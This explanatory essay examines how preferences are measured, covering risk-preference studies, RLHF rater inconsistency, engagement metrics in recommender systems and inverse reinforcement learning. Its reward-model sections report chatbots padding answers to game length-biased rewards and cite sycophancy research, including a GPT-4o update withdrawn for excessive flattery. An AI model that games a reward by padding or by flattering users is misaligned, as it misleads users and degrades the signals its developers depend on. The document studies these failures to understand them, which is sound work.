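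Suppose that 60% of people give the same answer when asked a yes-or-no question twice. It could be that 20% have a firm opinion and the other 80% toss a coin each time, or that everyone leans towards one answer and gives it 72% of the time. Asking a third time wouldn't help to distinguish these cases, because 40% of people would give the same answer all three times in both. Researchers rarely ask anyone the same question ten times, but doing so would distinguish them, because 20% of people would give the same answer every time in the first case and only 4% in the second.

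Averages can be stable even when individual answers aren't. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared AI responses that contained advertising. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the overall preferences in each half agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. Random answers cancel out in a large enough sample, but an effect of the wording would not if everyone read the same wording.

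### Do different measures of risk preference agree?

If a person has a stable taste for risk, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested this with 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, who each spent a day completing 39 measures:

- 22 measures of attitude, based on questions such as whether someone is generally a risk-taking person
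- 9 scores from behavioral tasks, mostly for real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon
- 8 reports of how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

A group of 109 people repeated the measures six months later.

| Type of measure | Average correlation with others of the same type | Average correlation with itself after six months |
|---|---|---|
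| Attitudes | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Behavioral tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a common rule of thumb that two measures of the same construct should correlate at 0.5 or more. The behavioral tasks correlated at only 0.06 with the attitude measures and 0.03 with the reports of risky activities. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone by their average position across the tasks, the result looked almost the same as a random ranking.

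Economists have traditionally trusted choices with money at stake over what people say about themselves, because people lose nothing by describing themselves inaccurately. In this study, the tasks did worse than the self-reports, partly because the task scores were unreliable, which limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure. A rough correction is to divide the correlation between two tasks by their reliability, which raises it from 0.08 to about 0.17 (0.08 ÷ 0.46). Frey and colleagues made this correction for each pair of measures, and the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained.

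They also found a general factor, a single score for what many of the measures have in common. It accounted for about 19% of all the variation, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 over six months. They see it as evidence that risk preference is a stable trait. But it reflects almost nothing of the behavioral tasks, and the other two types of measure both depend on what people report about themselves, so it could partly be a stable habit of describing oneself as daring. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence about impulsivity, where the opinions of people who know the person correlate at about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with behavioral tasks. This makes it unlikely that the self-reports are only bias.

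Results may differ across tasks because each task presents risk differently, leading people to construct a different preference for each one. Frey and colleagues also consider whether the payments were too small for people to take seriously. The lottery tasks did share a common factor, and people who were good with numbers tended to score slightly higher on it.

Later work has confirmed the disagreement. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from long-running surveys of 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between attitude measures, but about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. The estimated reliability of behavioral tasks was 0.25, compared with about 0.6 for the other two types. Unreliability explained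 less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether the two measures were of the same type and concerned the same part of life, such as health or investment.

A person may have a stable attitude to investment risk, but a lottery game is a poor way to measure it. An assistant that estimated someone's risk tolerance from such a game should therefore not use that estimate to choose their pension.

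### Repeated and reworded questions in AI training data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in human ratings of the kind used for RLHF. One of their two datasets was PRISM, for which 1,500 people around the world rated chatbots' responses. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), these people were deliberately given no guidelines on what makes a response good. The other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

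Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meanings of sentences to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had dealt with. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), compared with 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs they counted: it was 54.9% in a robustness check with 43,933 pairs and the same similarity threshold.

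Neither headline figure measures how often people contradict themselves. PRISM's raters scored the chatbot's response, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt. In the other 71 pairs, raters may have liked one response more.

The problem with the PluriHarms figure is that similar prompts may have been written to differ in harmfulness. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected their 150 prompts from the results. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs, which supplied 392 of the observations.

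For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while a similar one asks what personal details it keeps about its students. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the second as more harmful, and people did, by 22.7 points on average. Across the four pairs, 106 observations differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction, according to the definitions in the paper's appendix. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definitions don't fit the total of 240.) The 35.7% includes all 106, so in 44% of the supposed inconsistencies, the person had noticed a real difference.

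The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent provide better evidence. In these, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. But it's debatable whether even these pairs are equivalent, and only one researcher judged that. One of the reactor prompts is about ignoring alarms. The other is about maximizing power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering to a non-expert. On average, people rated the prompt about alarms 15 points higher.

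Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all identical, and sorted them by likely cause:

| Category | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
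| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, not among all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. They also sorted the cases largely by content, and usually called the scores non-attitudes if they could think of no reason to have a preference about a reply. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from this method.

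The scores given to "Hello" may also have an ordinary explanation, because PRISM's participants began each conversation by rating replies from up to four chatbots side by side. A friendly greeting might deserve 100 next to three curt ones and 50 next to three equally friendly ones.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts. They didn't use repeated questions to decide who was inconsistent. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

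inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings.

The filter removes raters whose ratio is near 1, on the assumption that their preferences are weak or absent. But a theme can contain both harmless and dangerous prompts. Someone who gives 10 to a sensible question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one could easily have a ratio near 1, while someone who gives about 90 to everything in the theme would have a low ratio and count as consistent. The filter may therefore remove some of the most discerning raters.

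This could also help explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To see how filtering affects majority judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the appendix, limiting the draw to the more consistent half of raters reversed the result for 17 prompts. That would be 11% of the 150, so the 18.6% must have some other basis. Limiting the draw to the less consistent half reversed the result for 11 prompts. Either way, a developer's choice of raters can change which prompts count as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their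 filter would lead to a better reward model.

### Could it be carelessness or ordinary noise?

Raters who click without reading would also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. The pairs of equivalent questions in PluriHarms give this reply some support. Only 5% of people gave very different scores to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% for a pair about computer security and 24% for the pair about reactors. Carelessness alone should have affected all three pairs. However, most people scored the Goldman Sachs questions close to 0, which left little room for their scores to vary.

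Carelessness is harder to rule out in PRISM. Most of the supposed non-attitudes concerned small talk and simple facts, which people might rate without much thought. An inattentive person can produce the same scores as someone with no opinion.

People may instead have real preferences and express them with some random error, as softmax assumes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often reasonable, and say a developer can defend treating a response that a person chooses in 75% of contexts as a weak preference. But they distinguish this case from people with no opinion, who have no preference for an average to reveal, and from people who react to wording, who will teach the model to react to wording too. They also argue that the inconsistency isn't symmetrical noise, because the less consistent raters were more lenient about harm. That argument relies on the ratio of variances, so it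 is weaker than their point about wording.

Repeating some items several times, as with the coin tossers, would help separate weak preferences from absent ones, and rewording others would show how much the wording matters.

### When people answer different questions

A person's ratings can be consistent and still not measure what the researcher had in mind. One rater may take a "helpful" reply to mean an informative one, another an emotionally supportive one, and a third one they can act on. Each may give the same scores every time, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret the word differently.

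Psychologists say a measure has measurement invariance if it works the same way for different groups of people. Without it, comparing or averaging the groups' scores is misleading. To check for it, researchers can compare people from two groups who have about the same total score and see whether they still answer a particular item differently. They can also ask people how they understood the question.

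Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more toxic behavior online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. These groups may disagree about how bad the prompts are, or they may understand "harmful" differently. Li and colleagues gave everyone the same examples for the two ends of the scale, which should help, but let people judge the middle by their own values. A developer might train the AI system to respond differently to different users if the groups disagree about values, but should rewrite the question first if they understand the word differently.

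### Where preferences are stable

People's preferences seem steadier when the options are clearly different. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were more consistent when they had called one response much better than the other, and the researchers used only these comparisons to test their models. Ghafouri and colleagues also think many judgments between clearly better and clearly worse responses reflect stable preferences.

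Preferences also seem to be more stable when the subject is familiar. In the surveys that Converse studied, people's party loyalty was much more stable than their opinions on policy. Most of them had thought of themselves as Democrats or Republicans for years, but few had thought much about policy questions such as who should own power stations.

People's general attitudes to risk are fairly stable, especially in middle age, although the correlation between their earlier and later answers falls as the years pass. Some habits are more stable. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.91 for reports of smoking, compared with 0.66 for attitudes to recreational risk and 0.33 for behavioral tasks about investment. But they note that reports of risky behavior also reflect addiction and opportunity, so a smoker who has wanted to quit for years can still have a very reliable score for smoking.

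## What do clicks and ratings measure when systems are trained on them?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products that people see online, learn mainly from engagement, meaning clicks, likes and time spent. But someone may open a video app every evening for years and wish every time that they had gone to bed earlier. Chatbot developers use reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers. In both cases the system acts on the preferences it infers, so its mistakes affect what people see next.

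### Two selves and a video app

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take them away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video it still wants more with probability q. Each video also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. On average,

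videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the videos the person wanted. The second covers the videos they watch after they have had enough, each of which reduces welfare by W and adds no benefit. If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the person wants five videos on average. The platform then makes its videos harder to stop watching:

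| p | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees only the number of videos watched would count every change up to 0.9 as an improvement, and then lose the user without warning. A 14-video session can also be good for the user, so session length alone doesn't show whether the user is better off. If the platform instead found videos that held the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at about 0.93 and p at 0, the average session would still be 14 videos and welfare would be 28.

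Welfare can rise with some impulsive watching if the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 3 to 3 + p. Welfare then peaks at about 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and the person watches six videos. After that, sessions keep getting longer, up to about 20 videos, when welfare is back to zero.

Engagement can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap might learn how from one good video worth 10, or from a series of five worth 2 each. If the time spent on each video is worth 1, the single video leaves them 9 better off and the series only 5, but the series gets five times the engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content appeals much to impulse and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is close to the best a platform can do.

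They also suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay. If someone wanted five videos and watched 14, the nine extra imply that p is 0.9. This works only if the reflective self's wishes are the person's real preferences, which the model assumes. Infante and colleagues, who doubted that there is a rational agent beneath people's mistakes, would ask why the planning self's wishes should take priority over the watching self's, a question that can't be settled from viewing records.

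### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

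Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (by 0.24). In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. A company that looked only at time spent would have missed the lower ratings for political tweets.

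The researchers then simulated a feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked their own. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed contained much less of this hostility and favored the reader's own side no more than the other feeds did.

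The effects on stated preference are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Some people probably also say they don't want angry political tweets because that is the respectable answer. The audit shows that engagement and stated preference differ on political tweets, but it can't show how far each is from what people really want.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. Participants blamed algorithms that put engagement before quality. The study can't show how common this mismatch is, because the researchers deliberately excluded people without it.

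Clicks can also be attempts to steer the algorithm. A listener might enjoy a silly song but skip it to avoid a week of similar ones. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people behaved quite differently depending on what the researchers told them the system was learning from, although the system was the same.

### Engagement as imperfect evidence of value

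One response is to use engagement as evidence without treating it as the goal. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treated the value of a Twitter notification as an unobserved construct. To connect it to behavior, they needed one action whose meaning they were sure of. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. From three days of data, they then estimated how strongly other actions indicate value, starting from a probability of 50%:

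| Action | Probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 95% |

These figures depend heavily on the model. People often click on a notification before pressing "See less often", because they need to see the tweet to judge it. In a version of the model that ignored this, a click lowered the probability of value to 32%. The researchers preferred the full model partly because it matched their expectation that clicks are a good sign. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but it makes the result weak evidence that clicks are a good sign.

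The researchers also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. An algorithm designed to get clicks will get more of them whether or not people value the content, so comparing the two groups could lead the researchers to mistake successful clickbait for valued content. They acknowledge this problem and also point out that people sometimes reply because they are angry, which makes 93% look rather high.

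### Field tests of stated preferences

Companies have recently tested rankings that use survey answers. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of Facebook's short videos how well a video matched their interests, then trained a model to predict the answers. Viewers confirmed 48.3% of the good matches identified by Meta's earlier rules and 63.2% of those identified by the new model. Meta then used the predictions as one input to its ranking in a test with over ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

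How well viewers' answers predict their behavior depends on the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, compared three questions: whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more like it. Answers about returning raised the accuracy of predictions about who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%, while answers to the other two questions made no significant difference. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used predicted answers about returning reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6% but increased sessions per user by only 0.03%.

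In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning to an app is better evidence of welfare than a long session, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But returning is a low standard, since the viewer in the earlier example keeps coming back when p is 0.9, even though each session is worth a tenth of what it could be. Many people also open apps out of habit, and those returns may show little about their reflective wishes.

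*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested a more direct method, interviewing people about what they wanted and building a feed from their answers. Of the participants, 48% preferred the interview feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. Among people who stated their wishes through a structured manual method instead, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the baseline, so how people are asked seems to matter a good deal.

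Behavioral data can also help people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalized rankings left consumers substantially better off than a standard list of bestsellers did, though some gained much more than others. They measured the benefit as consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's value to the buyer exceeds its price. Economists usually estimate this from choices, so this measure would not reveal purchases that people regret.

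Both of Meta's tests kept engagement data and added survey answers to it. This seems sensible because a company can record every click but can survey users about only a small share of views.

### Why reward models favor long and flattering answers

Reward models for chatbots learn from explicit judgments rather than clicks, but a rater who picks one of two answers is still making a choice, often quickly and about a subject they don't know well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes this stage of training as largely about style. People do care about style, but a reward model can also learn to favor style when raters were trying to judge something else.

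Suppose raters want accurate answers but have time to check the facts in only 40% of pairs. In the other 60%, they choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one half the time, length alone would predict 80% of their choices. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favor length, and a chatbot trained against it could raise its score by padding its answers.

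Face classifiers can rely on confounds in the same way, but RLHF makes the problem worse by training the chatbot to produce more of whatever the reward model favors. Longer answers may have been more informative in the original comparisons, but they no longer are once the chatbot has learned to pad them.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained chatbots with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had given in their tests. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters missed more factual errors when the text sounded assertive. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in existing comparisons that people were more likely to choose an answer if it agreed with their views. Much of the best-known evidence dates from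 2023 and 2024, so these effects may be a different size in current systems.

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In 2024, its operators estimated that headings, lists and bold type influenced these votes, but far less than length did.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the update made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

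### How well do the corrections work?

Researchers can estimate how much length affects a judgment and then subtract that effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) for a test in which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers with those of a reference model. Before the correction, one model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be wordy. The correction changed these figures to 41.9% and 51.6%, removing about three-quarters of the gap. It also raised the correlation between the test's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

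This is a large improvement, but a statistical correction for length can't separate padding from useful detail. If people choose a longer recipe because it includes the oven temperature, subtracting the effect of length removes some of the credit for including it. A researcher could instead have people compare the shorter recipe with two equally long versions, one padded without new information and one that adds the temperature.

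The correction also covers only the features that researchers thought to measure. Length is easy to count, but flattery is harder to detect because a correct answer often agrees with the user. A developer could ask the chatbot the same question while posing as users with opposite opinions, and penalize it for changing its answer. That would work for factual questions, but not for advice that should depend on what the user wants.

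Developers also commonly limit how far RLHF can move a chatbot from its earlier behavior. This reduces the damage from a bad score but also limits the benefit from a good one.

### One score for many people

Even if every rater judged carefully, a single reward model would have to combine the preferences of people who want different things. If people choose answer A over answer B in 60% of comparisons, a softmax model gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's. The difference is the same whether everyone slightly prefers A or 60% of people love it and 40% hate it. A chatbot that always gives answer A would suit people fairly well in the first case but fail two-fifths of them in the second.

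With more than two answers, the pooled score can even disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. If each pair comes up equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
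| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Softmax gives B the highest score because people choose B most often overall. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking therefore depends partly on which answers the developer compared.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) connects this kind of pooling to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. The Borda count is a reasonable way to reach a compromise, and in this example it picks B, which nobody ranks last. But the result is a group decision under one voting rule and may not match any one person's preferences.

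If people choose consistently, pooling also ignores how strongly they feel. Suppose 60% of users like jokes in medical answers and would gain 1 unit of benefit from them, while 40% find them upsetting and would lose 5. Jokes win 60% of the comparisons, but including them leaves users worse off by an average of 1.4 units. Separate scores for the two groups would help if the developer can tell which group a user belongs to.

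The Twitter model of value has a similar limitation because it uses the same 93% for every reply. A user who replies only when furious would seem to value the notifications that annoy them most.

### Does a useful proxy have to be valid?

Many engineers would say that a score doesn't have to measure preferences correctly as long as it leads to better products. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes an "inference culture" in economics, where the goal is to understand the world, from a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, where the goal is to act in it. In a control culture, a reward model is a tool for training a chatbot, and if the chatbot improves, the engineer has little reason to care whether the score captures anyone's preferences.

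This defense is strongest when someone can check the outcome without using the score. Suppose a developer trains a programming assistant on raters' choices and then runs its code on tests that neither the raters nor the assistant have seen. If more of the programs work, the training helped, even if raters chose answers for their neat layout. Lambert describes a newer form of training that directly rewards correct answers in areas where answers can be checked. That training doesn't help with a condolence letter, which has no separate test.

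A separate check supports only claims about the outcome it measures. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, over six months around the 2024 American election. The alternatives promoted material such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both political sides. On average, they reduced an index of hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't measurably change. These results support using the alternative rankings to reduce hostility slightly, but not to give users more of what they want.

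The defense is weaker when the check resembles the training signal. When OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update before release, the users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. Users' approval was a poor check because the training had rewarded the chatbot for getting it. Meta's field test has a milder form of this problem. The higher survey ratings came from the same question whose answers the model was trained to predict, and the higher engagement could come from either of the two selves that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

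Developers also need to repeat the check as training continues. With the hurried raters, early training might make answers more accurate as well as longer, because detailed answers in the original comparisons were often better. Further training to raise the same score could then add only padding. An accuracy test after the early training would show a real improvement, but it would not measure the accuracy of the chatbot that the developer eventually releases.

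## What evidence would show that a learned preference is real?

A developer can defend a reward model by showing that it improved a chatbot, but that doesn't show the model learned what a person wants, because a useful score can reflect a habit, a false belief or the length of an answer. Seven kinds of evidence can help support that stronger claim, from asking the same question twice to asking whether the person accepts the inferred preference after reflection. They are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but each rules out a different alternative explanation, so passing one test doesn't make the others unnecessary.

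*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews research on how people choose routes and plan their days, and matches each kind of evidence to the claims it can support. Predictions of unseen trips support claims about the same kind of traveler on the same roads, while tests in a new setting support claims about transfer. To show that a method has recovered preferences, researchers need an intervention, or data from decision-makers whose preferences they already know. The review found little evidence from real interventions or from transfer between road networks.

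### Repeated and unseen choices

Repeated measurement rules out a fluke. In Frey and colleagues' study, attitudes to risk were fairly stable over six months. Ghafouri and colleagues would also vary the wording and order of the questions, because people in a hurry may pick the first acceptable answer. But something other than preference can produce the same choice just as reliably, as when a shopper always reaches for the nearer jar.

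Researchers can also adjust a model until it fits their data. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, say that economists commonly do this, and that a good fit to the original data is therefore weak evidence. Testing the model on unseen choices addresses this problem, because a model that has only memorized its data will predict them badly. In an early success for inverse reinforcement learning, a maximum-entropy model predicted nearly 80% of taxi routes in a held-out Pittsburgh sample, according to Rawat and Rust.

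*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", which is also a result about prediction. Route quality here means how often a model's best route exactly matched the one a traveler took. For car trips worldwide, the match rate was 42.8% with a hand-designed rule based on travel time and some penalties, and 49.6% with the learned reward. That is a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or about 16% relative to the hand-designed rule. The relative gain for two-wheelers was 24%.

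This is a substantial gain at such a scale, and the learned reward has a practical advantage over imitation because it works for any destination. But the gain is weak evidence about what travelers want. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some matches may show only that people follow directions. Drivers may also avoid a street because they wrongly expect a jam there, and the model would learn this as a dislike of the street.

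The researchers acknowledge that many rewards could produce the same trips, and their assumptions about how drivers choose made little difference to accuracy. In a smaller set of cities, they compared Boltzmann rationality, maximum entropy and a method in between. With the same type of reward function, the three matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of car trips.

### Why more choices can't break a tie

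Each of the café visitor's choices is equally probable under the two rewards, one for someone who likes the café and the other for someone who loves the walk there. We find the probability of a whole record of choices by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices, so the record is also equally probable under both. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations change only if one makes the record more probable than the other. If we thought at the start that the first reward was three times as likely as the second, we should still think so after a million choices. Held-out choices from the same setting don't help, because the two rewards predict those equally well too.

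Villin and colleagues explain this by how sensitive the best policy is to a small change in the reward. For some changes, the sensitivity in a given environment is exactly zero, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal them.

We can learn more from a single choice in a different environment than from the million. Suppose the diversion that leads walkers back home is in place and the person knows about it. Someone who likes the café would then stay home half the time, while someone who loves the walk would stay home about once in 8,000 mornings. If the person stays home on the first morning, the odds shift by a factor of about 4,000 toward the café. If they set out, the odds shift by a factor of only 2 toward the walk, and we would need to watch for a few more mornings.

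### Choices in a changed environment

A second environment can separate rewards that fit the first one equally well, as Cao and colleagues proved in general terms. It can also expose a program that has only copied actions, as it did in Fu and colleagues' test with the damaged ant. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the scores.

On the damaged body, the program that had copied the healthy ant scored −58.8, averaged over five runs. An ant trained on the learned reward scored 130.3, only about 40% of the 315.5 scored by an ant trained on the true reward.

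In a separate test on an undamaged ant, the copying program scored 1,359 and Fu and colleagues' method scored 1,089 when its reward could depend only on the state, as in the transfer test. A researcher who compared the two only on the undamaged ant would have chosen the copying program, which failed the transfer test.

The transfer result is also fairly fragile. In *oIRL* (2020), the same method scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with legs twice the normal length. *f-IRL* (2020) reports an unsuccessful attempt to match the published score on the damaged ant. A learned reward can therefore pass one transfer test and fail another, so anyone who calls it "portable" should specify the changes under which it still worked.

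People's surroundings also change on their own, though researchers rarely control when. Todd and Wolpin describe a 1992 test by the economists Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise. A firm's pension plan gave workers a strong incentive to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine and colleagues fitted models to earlier data and forecast the response to the bonus. A model in which workers plan ahead did better than a statistical model that didn't represent their reasons. But everyone eligible got the offer at once, so anything else that affected retirement that year could have made either forecast more or less accurate.

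### Response to a randomized intervention

If researchers randomly assign who gets an offer, other events should affect both groups equally. The researchers can then fit a model to the people who didn't get the offer and forecast how the others will respond.

Todd and Wolpin did this with PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income. For the evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages joined the program and 186 served as controls. Todd and Wolpin studied landless families, 1,362 in the control villages and 1,949 in the program villages, and fitted their model without any data from families receiving the subsidy. The numbers here come from their 2003 working paper. The final version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, appeared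 in 2006.

The difficulty was that schooling was free everywhere, so the data contained no differences in price from which to predict the effect of a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead, because a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could earn. In a simplified version of their model,

probability of attending = Φ((α + b − w) ÷ σ),

where α is the average value that parents put on schooling, b is the subsidy, w is the child's wage, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose α is 10,000 pesos a year, σ is 4,000 and the child could earn 9,000. Without a subsidy, the probability of attending is Φ(0.25), or 60%. A subsidy of 2,000 raises it to Φ(0.75), or 77%, which is also what the model gives for a child who could earn only 7,000. Differences in wages between families can therefore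 stand in for a subsidy that nobody has received.

The full model was much larger. Each year, parents decided whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 would study, work or stay at home (work was possible only from 12). Its forecasts for children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidized villages were very close:

| Group | Forecast attendance | Actual attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% | 74.4% |
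| Boys | 77.1% | 76.3% |

Forecasting the attendance rate is easier than forecasting how much the subsidy changes it, because most of these children would have attended anyway. The model also predicted the change well for girls. It predicted a rise of 10.1 percentage points in the treatment villages, and estimates from the experiment ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. For boys it predicted a rise of similar size, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. It also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age.

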